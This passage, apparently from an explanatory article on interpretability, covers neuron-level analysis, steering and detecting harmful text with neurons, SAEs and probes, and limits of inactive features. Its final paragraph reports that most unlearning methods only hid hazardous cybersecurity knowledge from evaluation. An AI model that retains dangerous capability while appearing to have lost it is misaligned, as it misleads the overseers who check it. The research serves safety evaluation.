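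*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Across the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This measure would not count a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions.

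Neurons can be readable and still be too small a unit for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Similarly, Nanda says in the Hindustan Times report that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, because it may play another role in combination with other neurons.

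### Using features that are not unique

Some researchers care less about finding the units a network uses than about having tools that work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this approach pragmatic interpretability and associates it with safety interventions aimed at proxy tasks.

Detection and steering often do not require a unique dictionary. If the codes of two dictionaries are related by an invertible linear map, every linear classifier on one has an exact equivalent on the other. A steering vector has the same effect on the network whichever dictionary it came from. Researchers can measure performance on both tasks directly.

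Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in this way, without training a dictionary or labelling examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Linear probes also did much better than Joshi and colleagues' autoencoders on sycophancy and refusal. A supervised classifier is therefore the right baseline for an SAE feature when labels are available.

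The practical approach is weakest when people draw conclusions from a feature being inactive. Absorption can keep a feature for words beginning with S inactive on "short", and the SAE atoms in Bal's toy network could steer features they never detected. Bal advises using SAE signals only to select cases for closer review, and never to trigger or withhold an action automatically. A feature needs separate tests for detection and steering, and researchers have to repeat them whenever they retrain the SAE.

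Good results on a proxy task can also hide what is happening inside the network. Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and one could judge their success by the model's answers alone. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. They used the models' neurons to help show how.
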